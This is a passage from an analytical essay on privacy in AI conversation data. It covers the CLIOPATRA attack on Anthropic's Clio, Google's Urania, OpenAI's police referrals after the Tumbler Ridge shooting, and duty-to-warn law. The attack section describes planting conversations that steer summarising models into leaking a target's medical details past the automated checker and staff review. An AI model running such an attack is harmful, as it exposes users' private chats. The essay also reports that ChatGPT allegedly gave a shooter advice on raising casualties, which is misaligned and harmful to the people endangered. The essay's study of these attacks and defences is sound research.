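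The tests also had no attacker. Nobody was trying to make the system reveal anything.

### The CLIOPATRA attack

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) did try in *CLIOPATRA*, which they first released in March 2026 and later revised. De Cristofaro had worked on the Oyster card attacks, and Kairouz on Urania, Google's alternative to Clio.

In their attack, someone opens accounts and plants conversations that Clio is likely to group with the target's. The planted text also manipulates the models that write the summaries, so that the group's description reveals what the target wrote. The attacker then reads the published description. This requires several things:

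- The target's conversation is in the sample that Clio analyses.
- The attacker knows a little about the target. In the main test, this was the person's age, gender and one symptom.
- The attacker knows which models Clio uses and, ideally, the minimum group size.
- The attacker can see the finished descriptions.

Annamalai and colleagues attacked their own copy of Clio, which they built from its published prompts, and left Anthropic's system alone. They filled it with 1,000 chats from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with AI models, and added invented medical chats as targets. The attacker had to work out which of 47 diseases each of 100 targets had. An AI model that saw only the age, gender and symptom guessed correctly 22% of the time. The attack did better with every family of models they tried:

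| Models running the copy of Clio | Correct, searching descriptions for keywords | Correct, with an AI model reading the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71% | 81% |
| Gemma | 37% | 44% |
| LLaMA | 37% | 42% |
| Claude | 34% | 39% |

The paper's abstract gives a success rate of "up to 65%", which matches none of these figures. In the Claude row, the most relevant to Anthropic, the attack raised the success rate from 22% to 39%.

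Those percentages include guesses the attacker made when the descriptions revealed nothing. A more cautious version of the attack answered only when it found a disease in a matching description. With Claude models, it answered for 17 of the 100 targets and was right every time. This is arguably worse for the people affected, because the attacker knows which answers to trust.

The attack became much less effective as the sample grew. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the cautious version gave an answer for 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Its answers were still all correct at the largest size, but they covered only about two of the 100 targets. The outside studies that Anthropic published in August 2026 used about 250,000 conversations each, and an earlier Anthropic study used more than four million.

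Annamalai and colleagues gave Clio's built-in checker 163 group descriptions from which they had extracted a disease, across all four families of models, and it failed to flag any of them. It gave full marks to more than half. Its explanations were that the descriptions contained no names or places, and that age and gender are common facts.

The checker's rating was reasonable by its own scale, because a stranger couldn't identify a 63-year-old woman with swollen ankles. But Ruth's neighbour might, just as the neighbour could use two small phone counts to work out that she was at home. A checker that processes only the description can't account for what the reader already knows.

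### Anthropic's response

Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic. The company questioned how feasible the attack was but acknowledged the general risk. It said it was exploring better filters and tighter limits on access to Clio.

In August 2026 Anthropic published group descriptions from three outside studies. It had first given the descriptions to privacy researchers at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify someone. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the researchers identified no one, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project because the description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. In response, Anthropic promised to raise the minimum group size substantially in future studies and to change how it generates descriptions.

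The audit doesn't rule out the attack in CLIOPATRA, because the Imperial researchers worked only with finished descriptions and didn't plant any conversations. Anthropic separately judged such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. The attacker wouldn't know a study's dates or question in advance. The planted conversations would also have to be selected in random sampling, form a large enough group, and get past both the automated checks and the staff who read every description.

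Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people who know them, could learn a study's design and timing. They also point to Anthropic's reports of malicious users who have enormous numbers of conversations with Claude. They tested a version of the attack that disguises the description as a harmless topic, a disguise staff could easily miss.

Anthropic's best argument is that it analyzes only a sample of conversations. Every CLIOPATRA test included the target's conversation in the sample, but a real attacker can't guarantee that. Suppose Anthropic draws 250,000 conversations from 25 million. Ruth's conversation has a 1% chance of being selected, and if the attack then works 2% of the time, it succeeds about once in 5,000 attempts. The attacker would also need to plant about 5,000 conversations to get 50 into the sample.

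A larger minimum group size should help too. If the minimum were 1,000 and the model still wrote each description from 50 randomly chosen sentences, Ruth's sentence would be among them at most 5% of the time.

So a large study probably poses little risk to any one user. But Anthropic's case for Clio was that its layers of protection would make up for one another's failures, and the attack got one piece of planted text past every automated layer. Tamkin and colleagues had warned that failures might be correlated across stages.

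### Why descriptions are harder to control than counts

Removing Ruth's conversation lowers her group's count by one, whatever she wrote, so a little random noise can hide the difference. But one unusual conversation might leave the group's description unchanged, or it might add a phrase about hospital staff with swollen ankles. Differential privacy sets the amount of noise according to the most that one conversation can change the result, and nobody can work out that limit for a paragraph written by a language model.

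A minimum group size also protects text less well than it protects counts. When EE reported on a group of at least 50 customers, each customer contributed at most a fiftieth of the total, but a description of 50 conversations can still include a sentence taken from one of them.

In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) tested an extreme case by generating 3,000 artificial conversations, planting traceable strings such as invented email addresses in many of them, and sorting the conversations into 54 groups. Summaries that quoted example conversations leaked a planted string in 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. Mehta then published only groups of at least 25 conversations and removed anything that looked like an email address, phone number or planted string. This stopped the leaks but reduced the number of published groups to 32.

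That success is less impressive because the filter was designed to match the format of the planted strings. The minimum group size probably contributed little. If the grouping was the same in both runs, at least 30 of the 32 larger groups had leaked before filtering. *CanaryBench* is a good reason never to publish quotations as examples of what a group contains. It isn't evidence that Clio leaks, since Clio's models paraphrase conversations and have instructions to omit personal details.

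Counts of conversations, like phone counts, can still reveal a withheld figure by subtraction. In Anthropic's example, 70% of a group of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, so the withheld figure for high frustration must be one conversation. Anthropic doesn't treat this as a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person, small group or organisation.

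### Google's differentially private version

*Urania* (2025), by Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google, avoids the problem of free text by withholding conversations from the model that writes the descriptions. The system groups conversations with a noisy form of k-means and adds noise to the size of each group. A model then picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords in each group, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common. Another model writes the description from those keywords alone.

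Ruth's conversation can therefore change the keyword counts by at most five in total. If the list includes "medication" but not "Elm Road", her street can't get into the description through the keywords. The guarantee doesn't depend on a model following its instructions, so planted text can't break it.

The price is detail. In one test, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. A simplified copy of Clio produced the description "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania produced "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues also measured how many of the simplified Clio's topics Urania recovered:

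| Urania's setting | Approximate total ε | Groups | Share of topics recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest privacy tested | 17 | 3,700 | 72.3% |
| Strongest privacy tested | 5 | 300 | 7.8% |

Without any noise, the share was 90.7%. Even the strongest privacy setting, ε = 5, is fairly weak, since it allows one conversation to change the probability of a result by a factor of about 148. AI judges preferred Urania's descriptions to the simplified Clio's in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but Liu and colleagues suspect that people would notice the missing detail.

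When Annamalai and colleagues ran their cautious attack on Urania with Claude models, the attack was correct 48% of the time at ε = 25 and 65% at ε = 50, compared with 100% against Clio. Both values of ε are very loose privacy settings, so the noise helped even where the formal guarantee offered almost no protection.

More data greatly improves the trade-off, because the noise needed to hide one conversation stays the same as the groups grow. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses…*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used Urania to study 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini, and they report a total ε of at most 0.04. At that level, someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a given conversation was in the data could become at most 51% sure after seeing the results.

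Google's researchers still found about 800 groups with specific names, such as "Personalized Sports Jersey Edits for Photos", and learned that nearly 80% of conversations about social media trends involved pictures of people. However, the noise prevented precise comparisons of how people worded their requests. The study weakens the argument that formal guarantees make the results too vague to use, at least for a company with millions of conversations to analyse.

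Urania's guarantee covers one conversation at a time. By the simplest calculation, if Ruth had 100 conversations in the study, the 51% could rise to 98%. Liu and colleagues list protecting a user's whole history as an open problem. Researchers are working on alternatives to Urania. *SHIP* (2026) proposes another differentially private method and considers five systems with strict guarantees, including Urania.

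### How OpenAI studied ChatGPT

OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use relied on labels from fixed lists instead of free-text descriptions. According to Annamalai and colleagues, software first removed personal details from the chats. Five AI classifiers then labelled each chat from these lists, the longest of which had 333 entries. OpenAI published only results that covered at least 100 users.

The results are tables of counts, so the study resembles an operator's footfall data more than Clio does. Ruth's chat might add one to the count for "health advice", but no model writes a sentence about it. The drawback is that OpenAI could find only uses that fit the categories on its lists, whereas Clio can reveal uses that nobody thought to look for.

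Annamalai and colleagues argue that an attacker could still plant chats to push a rare category over the 100-user minimum, then subtract the planted chats. They didn't test this, and the attack would reveal at most a label.

### What outsiders can learn

Without studies like these, only the developers would know much about how people use AI. Tamkin and colleagues analysed a million Claude conversations and found that building websites and apps was the most common use, at over 10%. Conversations in Japanese were more likely than average to be about caring for elderly people.

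The three studies in 2026 went further because outsiders chose the questions. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford researchers found that in over half of theirs, people gave Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. This finding is useful to regulators, and a company might not have chosen to investigate the question.

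The percentages make the findings look more precise than they are. No outsider can read the conversations, so mistakes are hard to catch. Anthropic warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one. The instructions given to Claude also favour group names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. The published accuracy tests covered only conversation topics, not judgments about how users felt, the subject of the Oxford study. Anthropic therefore advises against using the groups to measure how common a harm is.

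As with phone data, the company decides on its users' behalf. Anthropic relies on its privacy policy, which lets it analyse "aggregated and anonymized" conversations. For the METR study of programming, it used only conversations from people who had allowed training, but it doesn't mention a similar restriction for the other two studies. Phone data can be analysed by location, but the 2024 version of Clio didn't support this, so nobody could have used it to map a street such as Elm Road.

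Public research of this kind seems worth the small risk to users, particularly if the minimum group size is larger. Google's results suggest that Anthropic could reduce the risk further by adding formal privacy guarantees to the descriptions it publishes and keeping the more detailed ones internal.

### From a group back to an account

For safety investigations, Anthropic's safety staff switch off Clio's minimum group sizes and privacy checker, and can trace a group back to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues disclose this and say that only a small number of authorised staff can see the results. These investigations also cover some business traffic, which Anthropic leaves out of its research.

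According to Anthropic's help page on Clio, employees get no access to raw conversations and the system never analyses a specific individual's behaviour. These claims can be true only of Clio's research use, so a user who read the help page but not the paper would get the wrong idea about the system as a whole.

Clio has clear benefits for safety. In one case, it found a large group of conversations from many accounts, all containing requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated and found a network of automated accounts producing spam, which they banned. Clio also helped uncover accounts reselling access to Claude. Before the 2024 American elections, staff used it to look for political misuse, and most of what they removed was ordinary campaigning material, which Anthropic's rules prohibit.

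Clio can also protect innocent users. Anthropic compared Clio's groups of conversations with the output of its other safety software and found that the software was wrongly flagging people who wanted help with their CVs or asked about monsters in Dungeons & Dragons.

Staff couldn't have banned the spam network if they had seen only anonymous groups, so some link to accounts is necessary. The main safeguards are that few people have access and that Anthropic doesn't punish anyone automatically for falling into a group. A person reviews the conversations first. The review matters because about 3% of conversations end up in a group where they don't clearly belong.

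Aggregate research and the search for organised abuse therefore need different rules, even when they run on the same software. Clio is also poorly suited to finding one dangerous user. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it detects only patterns across many conversations and would miss a single case of extreme misuse.

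## The Tumbler Ridge shooting: when a developer reports a user to the police

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier because of what she wrote about violence, but had not told the police. The case drew public attention to the monitoring of individual accounts and to whether developers should have a duty to report possibly dangerous users they find.

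### From the ban to the lawsuits

OpenAI's software flagged the account several times in June 2025, according to *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a policy brief by Owen and Hayes for two Canadian ministers. About a dozen employees then read the conversations, which described scenarios involving gun violence. Some recommended contacting the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to The Next Web (2026), which cites a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI closed the account without notifying anyone.

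The shooter killed her mother and half-brother, then went to the local secondary school and killed five pupils aged 12 and 13 and a teacher. *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Dupré, 2026) puts the number of injured at 27, while *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (Bloomberg, 2026) gives the early police figure of about 25. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack, according to a Canadian Press report in the Lethbridge Herald (2026). When the police released the shooter's name, the company discovered that she had opened a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

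The Wall Street Journal revealed the ban on 20 February, and Canadian ministers called OpenAI to a meeting in Ottawa four days later. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote in a letter to AI minister Evan Solomon that in June 2025 the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was its threshold for a referral to the police. She said OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would refer the same account if discovered today.

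According to the letter, OpenAI worked on the new criteria "several months ago", so it may have adopted them before the attack without applying them to accounts it had already banned. In March, Solomon asked the company to review every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether the RCMP should see it (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

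By late September, families affected by the shooting had brought 37 lawsuits against OpenAI. British Columbia had also sued the company in a federal court in San Francisco (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended a referral to the police, that the company's leaders refused, and that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy."

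OpenAI called the shooting an "unspeakable tragedy" and said it remained committed to working with governments and the police. It had already asked the court to dismiss dozens of the earlier claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, replied that OpenAI made its decision in the United States. When the province announced its suit on 21 September, no court had tested any of the allegations.

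OpenAI doesn't dispute that it flagged, reviewed and banned the account without telling the police. The open questions are whether the company had a legal duty to do more and whether a report to the police would have changed anything, since they would have needed grounds to act eight months before the attack.

Sharma said OpenAI had refused to give the shooter's chats to the province, but the magazine Mother Jones published details of them a few days later. According to Dupré's account of that investigation, the shooter used ChatGPT for months to imagine mass murder, and it gave her specific advice on increasing the number of casualties. If a court finds this is true, the case against OpenAI would rest on ChatGPT's role in the planning as well as on the company's silence.

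### How a developer monitors accounts

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how a chat can lead the company to report a user to the police. Suppose Ruth Hale, the invented phone subscriber, is writing a thriller about a gunman in a hospital and asks ChatGPT to improve a chapter.

1. Software scans the chat. It includes classifiers, which sort text into categories such as "violent threat", as well as blocklists and tools that recognise copies of known illegal files. A classifier flags Ruth's chapter.
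2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged text, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in Ruth's behaviour over time. The reviewer sees eleven earlier chapters and dismisses the flag.
3. If the reviewer had found a serious violation of the rules, OpenAI would have closed Ruth's account and tried to stop her from opening another. She could have appealed.
4. If the chat had suggested serious harm in the real world, OpenAI would have investigated further, using a structured set of criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.
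5. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time for OpenAI to refer them to the police. The company evidently thinks the June 2025 conversations fell short of the old threshold but meet the new one. It hasn't published a definition of "imminent" or "credible", so outsiders can't tell where the new threshold is.

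The appeals process covers bans and other penalties that OpenAI imposes. The document doesn't describe any way to contest a referral to the police, and a user might not learn about the referral until officers arrive.

In October OpenAI announced some measures short of calling the police. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if someone appears to be fixating on violence, and the company may pause the account after several such chats, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). ChatGPT will also give all users less detail about past mass attacks. These measures should help, because a ban alone is a poor response to a dangerous person. A ban removes them from one service, and unless the company catches their next account, it can no longer see what they are planning.

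### More than 200 referrals in three months

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI wrote in a post that "we made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company has hundreds of millions of users, so it reported about one in a million of them, or fewer. The post doesn't give the countries involved, the number of arrests or a figure for any earlier quarter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that nobody outside the company can check the total.

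OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news stories. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

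The farmer's lawyer says the farmer is not guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's side of the conversation. If that is true, OpenAI should change its practice, because a violent message can mean something different depending on whether ChatGPT had just suggested a story or asked a leading question. This case also isn't evidence about the 200 referrals. The farmer's detention began in June, 54 days before his release, so OpenAI must have reported him before the third quarter.

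Referrals are only one of the ways in which information about users reaches the authorities. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives figures for the others, which cover January to June 2026:

| Type of disclosure or request | Who starts it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Referral for possible violence | OpenAI | Over 200 (July to September) |
| Request for the content of chats | A government | 146 |
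| Request for other user data | A government | 620 |
| Emergency request | A government | 28 |
| Report of child sexual exploitation | OpenAI | 126,597 |

OpenAI made about 67 referrals a month, while governments requested the content of chats about 24 times a month. The company now seems to volunteer information about possible violence more often than governments ask for chats, although the figures cover different periods and one request can cover several people.

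Companies file far more reports of child exploitation because American law requires them to report such material when they find it, and because software can match many of the images to a database of known ones. Reviewers have no similar database to help them decide whether a violent paragraph is a plan, a fantasy or a chapter of Ruth's thriller.

### Why most flagged users are harmless

Attackers are so rare that even a very good classifier will flag mostly harmless people. Suppose a developer has 100 million users, ten of whom are planning an attack and reveal it in their chats. The classifier flags nine of the ten and wrongly flags only one in 1,000 of the other users. The chance that a flagged user is an attacker is

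P(attacker | flag) = sb / [sb + f(1 − b)]

Here b is the base rate, the share of all users who are attackers (one in ten million), s is the share of attackers the classifier flags (0.9), and f is the share of harmless users it flags (0.001). The result is 0.00009, or about one in 11,000. The classifier classifies 99.9% of users correctly, but it flags about 100,000 harmless people along with the nine attackers.

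Human review improves these odds a great deal. Suppose that reviewers pass on eight of the nine attackers and only 1% of the harmless users. Investigators then report seven of those eight attackers and 5% of the remaining harmless users:

| Stage | Attackers | Harmless users | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 10 | 99,999,990 | 0.00001% |
| Flagged by software | 9 | 100,000 | 0.009% |
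| Sent for investigation | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| Reported to the police | 7 | 50 | 12% |

In this example, the police hear about 50 harmless people and seven attackers. Many people would accept that if an officer only visited each person at home and asked a few questions, but not if all 57 spent weeks in custody.

Suppose the developer makes the classifier more sensitive to catch the tenth attacker, and it now flags one harmless user in 100. Staff would then have to read the chats of 900,000 more harmless people. At ten minutes each, that would take 150,000 hours, a year's full-time work for nearly 90 people. A company of OpenAI's size can afford to hire them, so the stronger objection is the loss of privacy. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages,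 which suggests that staffing has also been a problem.

The real share of justified referrals could be lower or higher than 12%. The harmless users whom the software flags are the ones who most resemble attackers, so reviewers may make more mistakes than the example assumes. But OpenAI also reports stalking and threats against relatives, which are much more common than mass shootings, so the share may be higher.

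Base rates are a strong argument against sending every flag to the police, but a much weaker defence of OpenAI's decision not to call them in June 2025, because people had already read the conversations and some wanted to call. To judge that decision fairly, we would need to know how many other accounts had alarmed reviewers as much without any violence following. OpenAI should clearly have called if there were only three, but its decision is easier to understand if there were 3,000.

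### The case for a duty to warn

Therapists in many American states already have a duty of this kind, which originated in a California murder case. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California that he was going to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who detained Poddar briefly and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later. In 1976 the state's supreme court ruled that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if the therapist concludes, or by the standards of the profession should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence.

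The argument for applying this to developers is that a life matters more than confidentiality, and that a company may be the only one that knows about the danger. OpenAI's reviewers can read the user's words and have time to study them. A developer also has a responsibility that a therapist normally doesn't, because its product may have encouraged the user or helped with a plan.

But a therapist has met the patient, knows their history and is trained to assess them, while a developer has a transcript from someone who may have given a false name. A therapist can also arrange treatment, whereas a developer can do little more than close the account or call somebody. A developer's position is therefore most like a therapist's after trained reviewers have studied a case and concluded that the user is dangerous.

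A legal duty that began at that point would avoid most of the base-rate problem, but it would have to specify whose conclusion counts. According to The Next Web, the employees who reviewed the Tumbler Ridge account saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others", but the company's leaders disagreed. If only the leaders' view counts, a company can escape the duty by overruling its staff. The law could require a referral whenever a qualified reviewer recommends one, unless a second qualified reviewer records reasons for disagreeing.

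The duty would also need a limit on the kind of threat it covers. California later restricted therapists' liability to cases where a patient makes a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. OpenAI's criteria are now broader, because a user doesn't have to mention a target. The broader criteria make sense for mass shootings, where the attacker may not have chosen particular victims, but they could lead to more mistaken reports.

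Even a justified warning may not prevent violence. The police spoke to Poddar and released him. British Columbia's claim that one call could have prevented the shooting may be right, but that depends on what the RCMP would have done with the information.

### The case against

The most obvious risk of reporting users to the police is harm to people who were never going to hurt anyone. A police visit can frighten a family, and it can turn violent if the person is in a mental health crisis. The people harmed have no say in where the developer sets its threshold for reporting. Emily Laidlaw, a Canadian expert on cybersecurity law, thinks the government could require AI companies to report threats but says reporting every suspicion is "just not workable", according to CFJC Today's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting*.

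Companies also have an incentive to report too many users. OpenAI faces dozens of lawsuits over an attacker it didn't report, and a harmless person who gets a visit from the police is much less likely to sue. A duty to warn would strengthen that incentive unless it came with a penalty for careless reports.

People who are afraid of their own violent thoughts may also stop talking about them. Many people have such thoughts and never act on them, and some tell a chatbot because they are ashamed to tell anyone else. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to calm these conversations down and direct people to help, but ChatGPT can't do that for people who stay away. Someone planning an attack can still download a model and run it on a computer that no company monitors.

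It is hard to know how large this effect would be. The economist Griffin Edwards estimated in 2014 that mandatory duty-to-warn laws for therapists increased homicides in American states by about 5%, possibly because patients said less or therapists avoided treating dangerous people. This is a single estimate based on comparisons between states, and people may treat a chatbot differently from a therapist. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a duty to warn saves lives overall.

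The objection that companies would become police informants is partly about who decides to share user data with the police. OpenAI's policy on government requests allows it to disclose user data only in response to valid legal process, or in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2025). A judge often has to approve a police request for someone's chats, but when OpenAI makes a referral, its own employees decide, using criteria that the public can't read in full. Solomon's request that OpenAI recheck a year of flagged messages shows how a government can also push a company to report more without passing a law.

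Another problem is that if companies must report only what they know, a company that never looks at its users' chats has nothing to report. To prevent this, a legislature would also have to require monitoring, and the state would then be ordering a search of every user's conversations. Courts in the United States might treat companies as agents of the government for carrying out these searches, and the evidence they found could become inadmissible.

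On balance, it seems justified to require developers to report users whom trained reviewers judge dangerous, but not to require them to look for such users or report every suspicion. The first requirement would cover a case like Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI had already done the monitoring. It would add few false reports as long as the reviewers are competent and have time to read each case properly.

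### Why aggregated data could not have identified the shooter

Nobody could have used aggregated data to make this referral. Suppose OpenAI had published only the number of users in each town who discussed gun violence with ChatGPT. Tumbler Ridge has about 2,400 residents, so its count would probably have been withheld for being far below the 100-user minimum that OpenAI applied in its 2025 study of ChatGPT.

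Without the minimum, the table might have shown a count of one. The police could have used that count to justify more patrols in the town, as in place-based prediction, but they wouldn't have known whom to visit. Differential privacy would have hidden even that one user by adding random noise to the count. Anthropic's staff can trace a Clio group back to accounts, but a single teenager writing about violence may not form a group.

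Developers can still let the public check their monitoring by publishing aggregate counts of the accounts their software flags, the accounts staff review, the accounts they report to the police, and the reports the police consider justified. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report, covering the second half of 2026, in early 2027. According to Rijo, OpenAI didn't commit in its October post to including any of these numbers.

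## Where the comparison between phone data and AI conversations holds and where it fails

"AI conversations" is too broad a category to compare with phone data as a whole. Anthropic's Clio research has much in common with Telefónica's hourly counts, but OpenAI's referrals to the police share almost nothing with them. The table therefore applies the five questions from the start to each case separately.

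| Case | Who gave permission? | For what purpose? | What left the holder? | What could someone recover? | Who is acted upon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London crime study | Telefónica | Billing, then crime prediction | Hourly counts for each cell | Possibly whether a person was counted | Residents of flagged areas, if police used the forecast |
| EE and Ipsos MORI | EE | Billing, then market research | Reports on groups of at least 50 | Possibly one person's details, by subtraction | People in the places or groups a client studies |
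| Training on personal accounts | The user, through a setting that starts switched on | Answering the user, then improving models | A model | Memorised text, mostly if it was repeated | Anyone who uses the model or is affected by its answers |
| Clio research | Anthropic | Answering the user, then studying how people use AI | Descriptions and sizes of groups | A fact from one chat, in attacks on a copy | Few people directly |
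| Referrals to the police | OpenAI | Answering the user, then preventing violence | A user's identity and messages | Everything, by design | The user |
| Court order for 20 million chats | A judge | Answering the user, then evidence about copyright | De-identified chats | Probably who wrote some of them | OpenAI and the publishers |

Training is the only use in the table for which users routinely get a choice. The reason is mostly legal. A developer that trains on chats can't easily claim that the data are anonymous. The only people in the last column who had a say were the two sides in the lawsuit, who could argue their case before the judge, and users who could turn training off.

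### What phone counts and conversations have in common

Aggregation alone doesn't make data anonymous in either field, because anonymity also depends on who will read the result. The EDPB illustrates this with *OC v Commission*, a case about whether a press release contained personal data. The release was meant for journalists, so the EU's Court of Justice considered whether an investigative journalist, who would be better than an average reader at identifying people, could work out who it was about. By the same reasoning, EE mainly had to worry about what its clients could work out from its reports. The group descriptions that Anthropic published in August 2026 have to stay anonymous to anyone who downloads them.

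A company also can't make data anonymous by giving it to a contractor. In another of the EDPB's examples, a retailer hires an agency to analyse customer records on its behalf. The records are personal data for the agency too, even if it can't identify anyone, because the retailer can. The same would apply if an operator or developer hired a firm to analyse coded records.

Minimum group sizes are weak protection in both fields because they control how many people are in a group, but not what a reader already knows about them. Anthropic accepts that no single number is safe. It says that narrowing a group down to 20 real people who want advice on ending a relationship is much worse than narrowing it down to 20 who like swimming. A threshold should therefore depend on the subject, which is a reason to doubt fixed figures such as EE's 50 or the 100 in OpenAI's study of ChatGPT. Annamalai and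 colleagues add that privacy audits are most informative when they assume an attacker stronger than the most practical one. That is sensible for published data, since nobody can take it back when attackers improve.

Removing identifiers from data can end a company's duty to ask people for consent, but the data can still affect those people. In 2022 a reporter paid $160 for a week of location data on visits to more than 600 clinics run by Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions and other healthcare. The data showed where groups of visitors came from, how long they stayed and where they went next, according to *Europe's cookie law is really a law about surveillance* (Domínguez de Olazábal and Casati, 2026). Someone hostile to the clinics could use such data against patients as a group without learning any names.

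European law partly recognises this. Under the EDPB's draft, information can relate to a person through its effect on them as well as through its content. A map used to send patrols to Elm Road affects Ruth Hale, the invented subscriber who lives there. But the map is personal data only if someone could also identify her from it, so the effect alone gives her no rights.

Anthropic uses Clio to study most chats without asking users because it regards the results as anonymous, which was also the phone company EE's best argument. The comparison doesn't extend to training. A developer that trains on chats needs another legal basis in Europe and has to let people object.

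In both fields, data can affect people who contributed none of it. *The Tyranny of Data?* (Lepri, Staiano and colleagues, 2016) describes credit card companies that cut a customer's limit because other people who shopped at the same places had poor repayment histories. With conversations, the effect is usually more diffuse. If a developer learns from its users' chats that questions about drug doses are often worrying, and makes its model less likely to answer them, a nurse who has never shared a chat gets worse help.

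Anthropic doesn't count conclusions about large groups of anonymous users as a privacy harm, and leaves concerns about groups to be addressed when each study is designed and approved. This is a reasonable definition of privacy, since learning that some Claude users are job hunting exposes nobody. But it means a study can pass a privacy audit that doesn't cover harm to groups. Someone other than the auditors has to check for that harm, and in the 2026 studies Anthropic's own staff had the final say on what to share.

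### What makes conversations harder to protect

A chat contains what someone said, and often names other people. Phone records without any content can be just as sensitive, as Domínguez de Olazábal and Casati point out, because repeated calls to an oncology department may reveal a diagnosis. The two kinds of data differ most after a company aggregates them. Aggregated phone data only counts the phones at each tower, so a call to the oncology department looks the same as a call to a pizzeria. A summary of a chat has to keep some of its meaning, or researchers can't learn anything from it.

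People also tell chatbots things they would never say to a phone company. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) lists health symptoms, legal strategies and relationship crises among the things people confide to these systems, which aren't bound by anything like professional secrecy. IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* reports that every provider studied kept the ability to have humans read consumers' chats. Only Google's Gemini prominently warned users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

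A trained model is harder to check than a table of counts. An operator can run every known attack on a table before publishing it, because the table does not change. A model generates new text for every prompt, so its developer can test only a sample of its possible outputs.

It is also harder to tell whether using people's chats was worthwhile, because a general-purpose model has no single target. The London model had one, so the researchers could measure how much phone data improved its predictions. In Europe, a developer that relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis for using personal data has to show that it couldn't achieve its aim with less of that data. This is almost impossible to judge when the aim is "a better model". Developers could make the judgement easier by training two versions of a model, with and without users' chats, and publishing how their performance differs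 in coding, health advice and other areas.

A broad purpose also makes it harder for users to decide whether to consent. Ruth can form an opinion about whether the police should use her phone records, but that's much harder to do about "improving our models", which could mean better help with spreadsheets or a more persuasive chatbot. But many people would object more to a specific use they dislike than to a vague one, so stating the purpose more precisely wouldn't necessarily lead more people to consent.

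### Whether confidentiality law covers a chatbot

If Ruth texts her sister about her swollen ankles, the EU's ePrivacy rules protect the message and limit what the phone operator can do with the record of it, but they may not protect the same words typed to a chatbot.

The rules extend beyond phone companies to messaging services, but EU law defines them narrowly. The definition quoted in Zwenneblog's *ePrivacy* (2024) covers only services that allow an exchange "between a finite number of persons" who choose its recipients. A chatbot isn't a person, so a conversation with one probably doesn't qualify. General data-protection law still applies, but it lets a developer rely on legitimate interests, which an operator can't do for traffic data.

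This difference is hard to defend on the merits, because Ruth has at least as much reason to want the chat kept private. Domínguez de Olazábal and Casati similarly complain that the current rules can protect the same message differently depending on how the law classifies the company that carries it. The European Commission proposed a broader ePrivacy law in 2017 but withdrew it in 2025 after years of disagreement.

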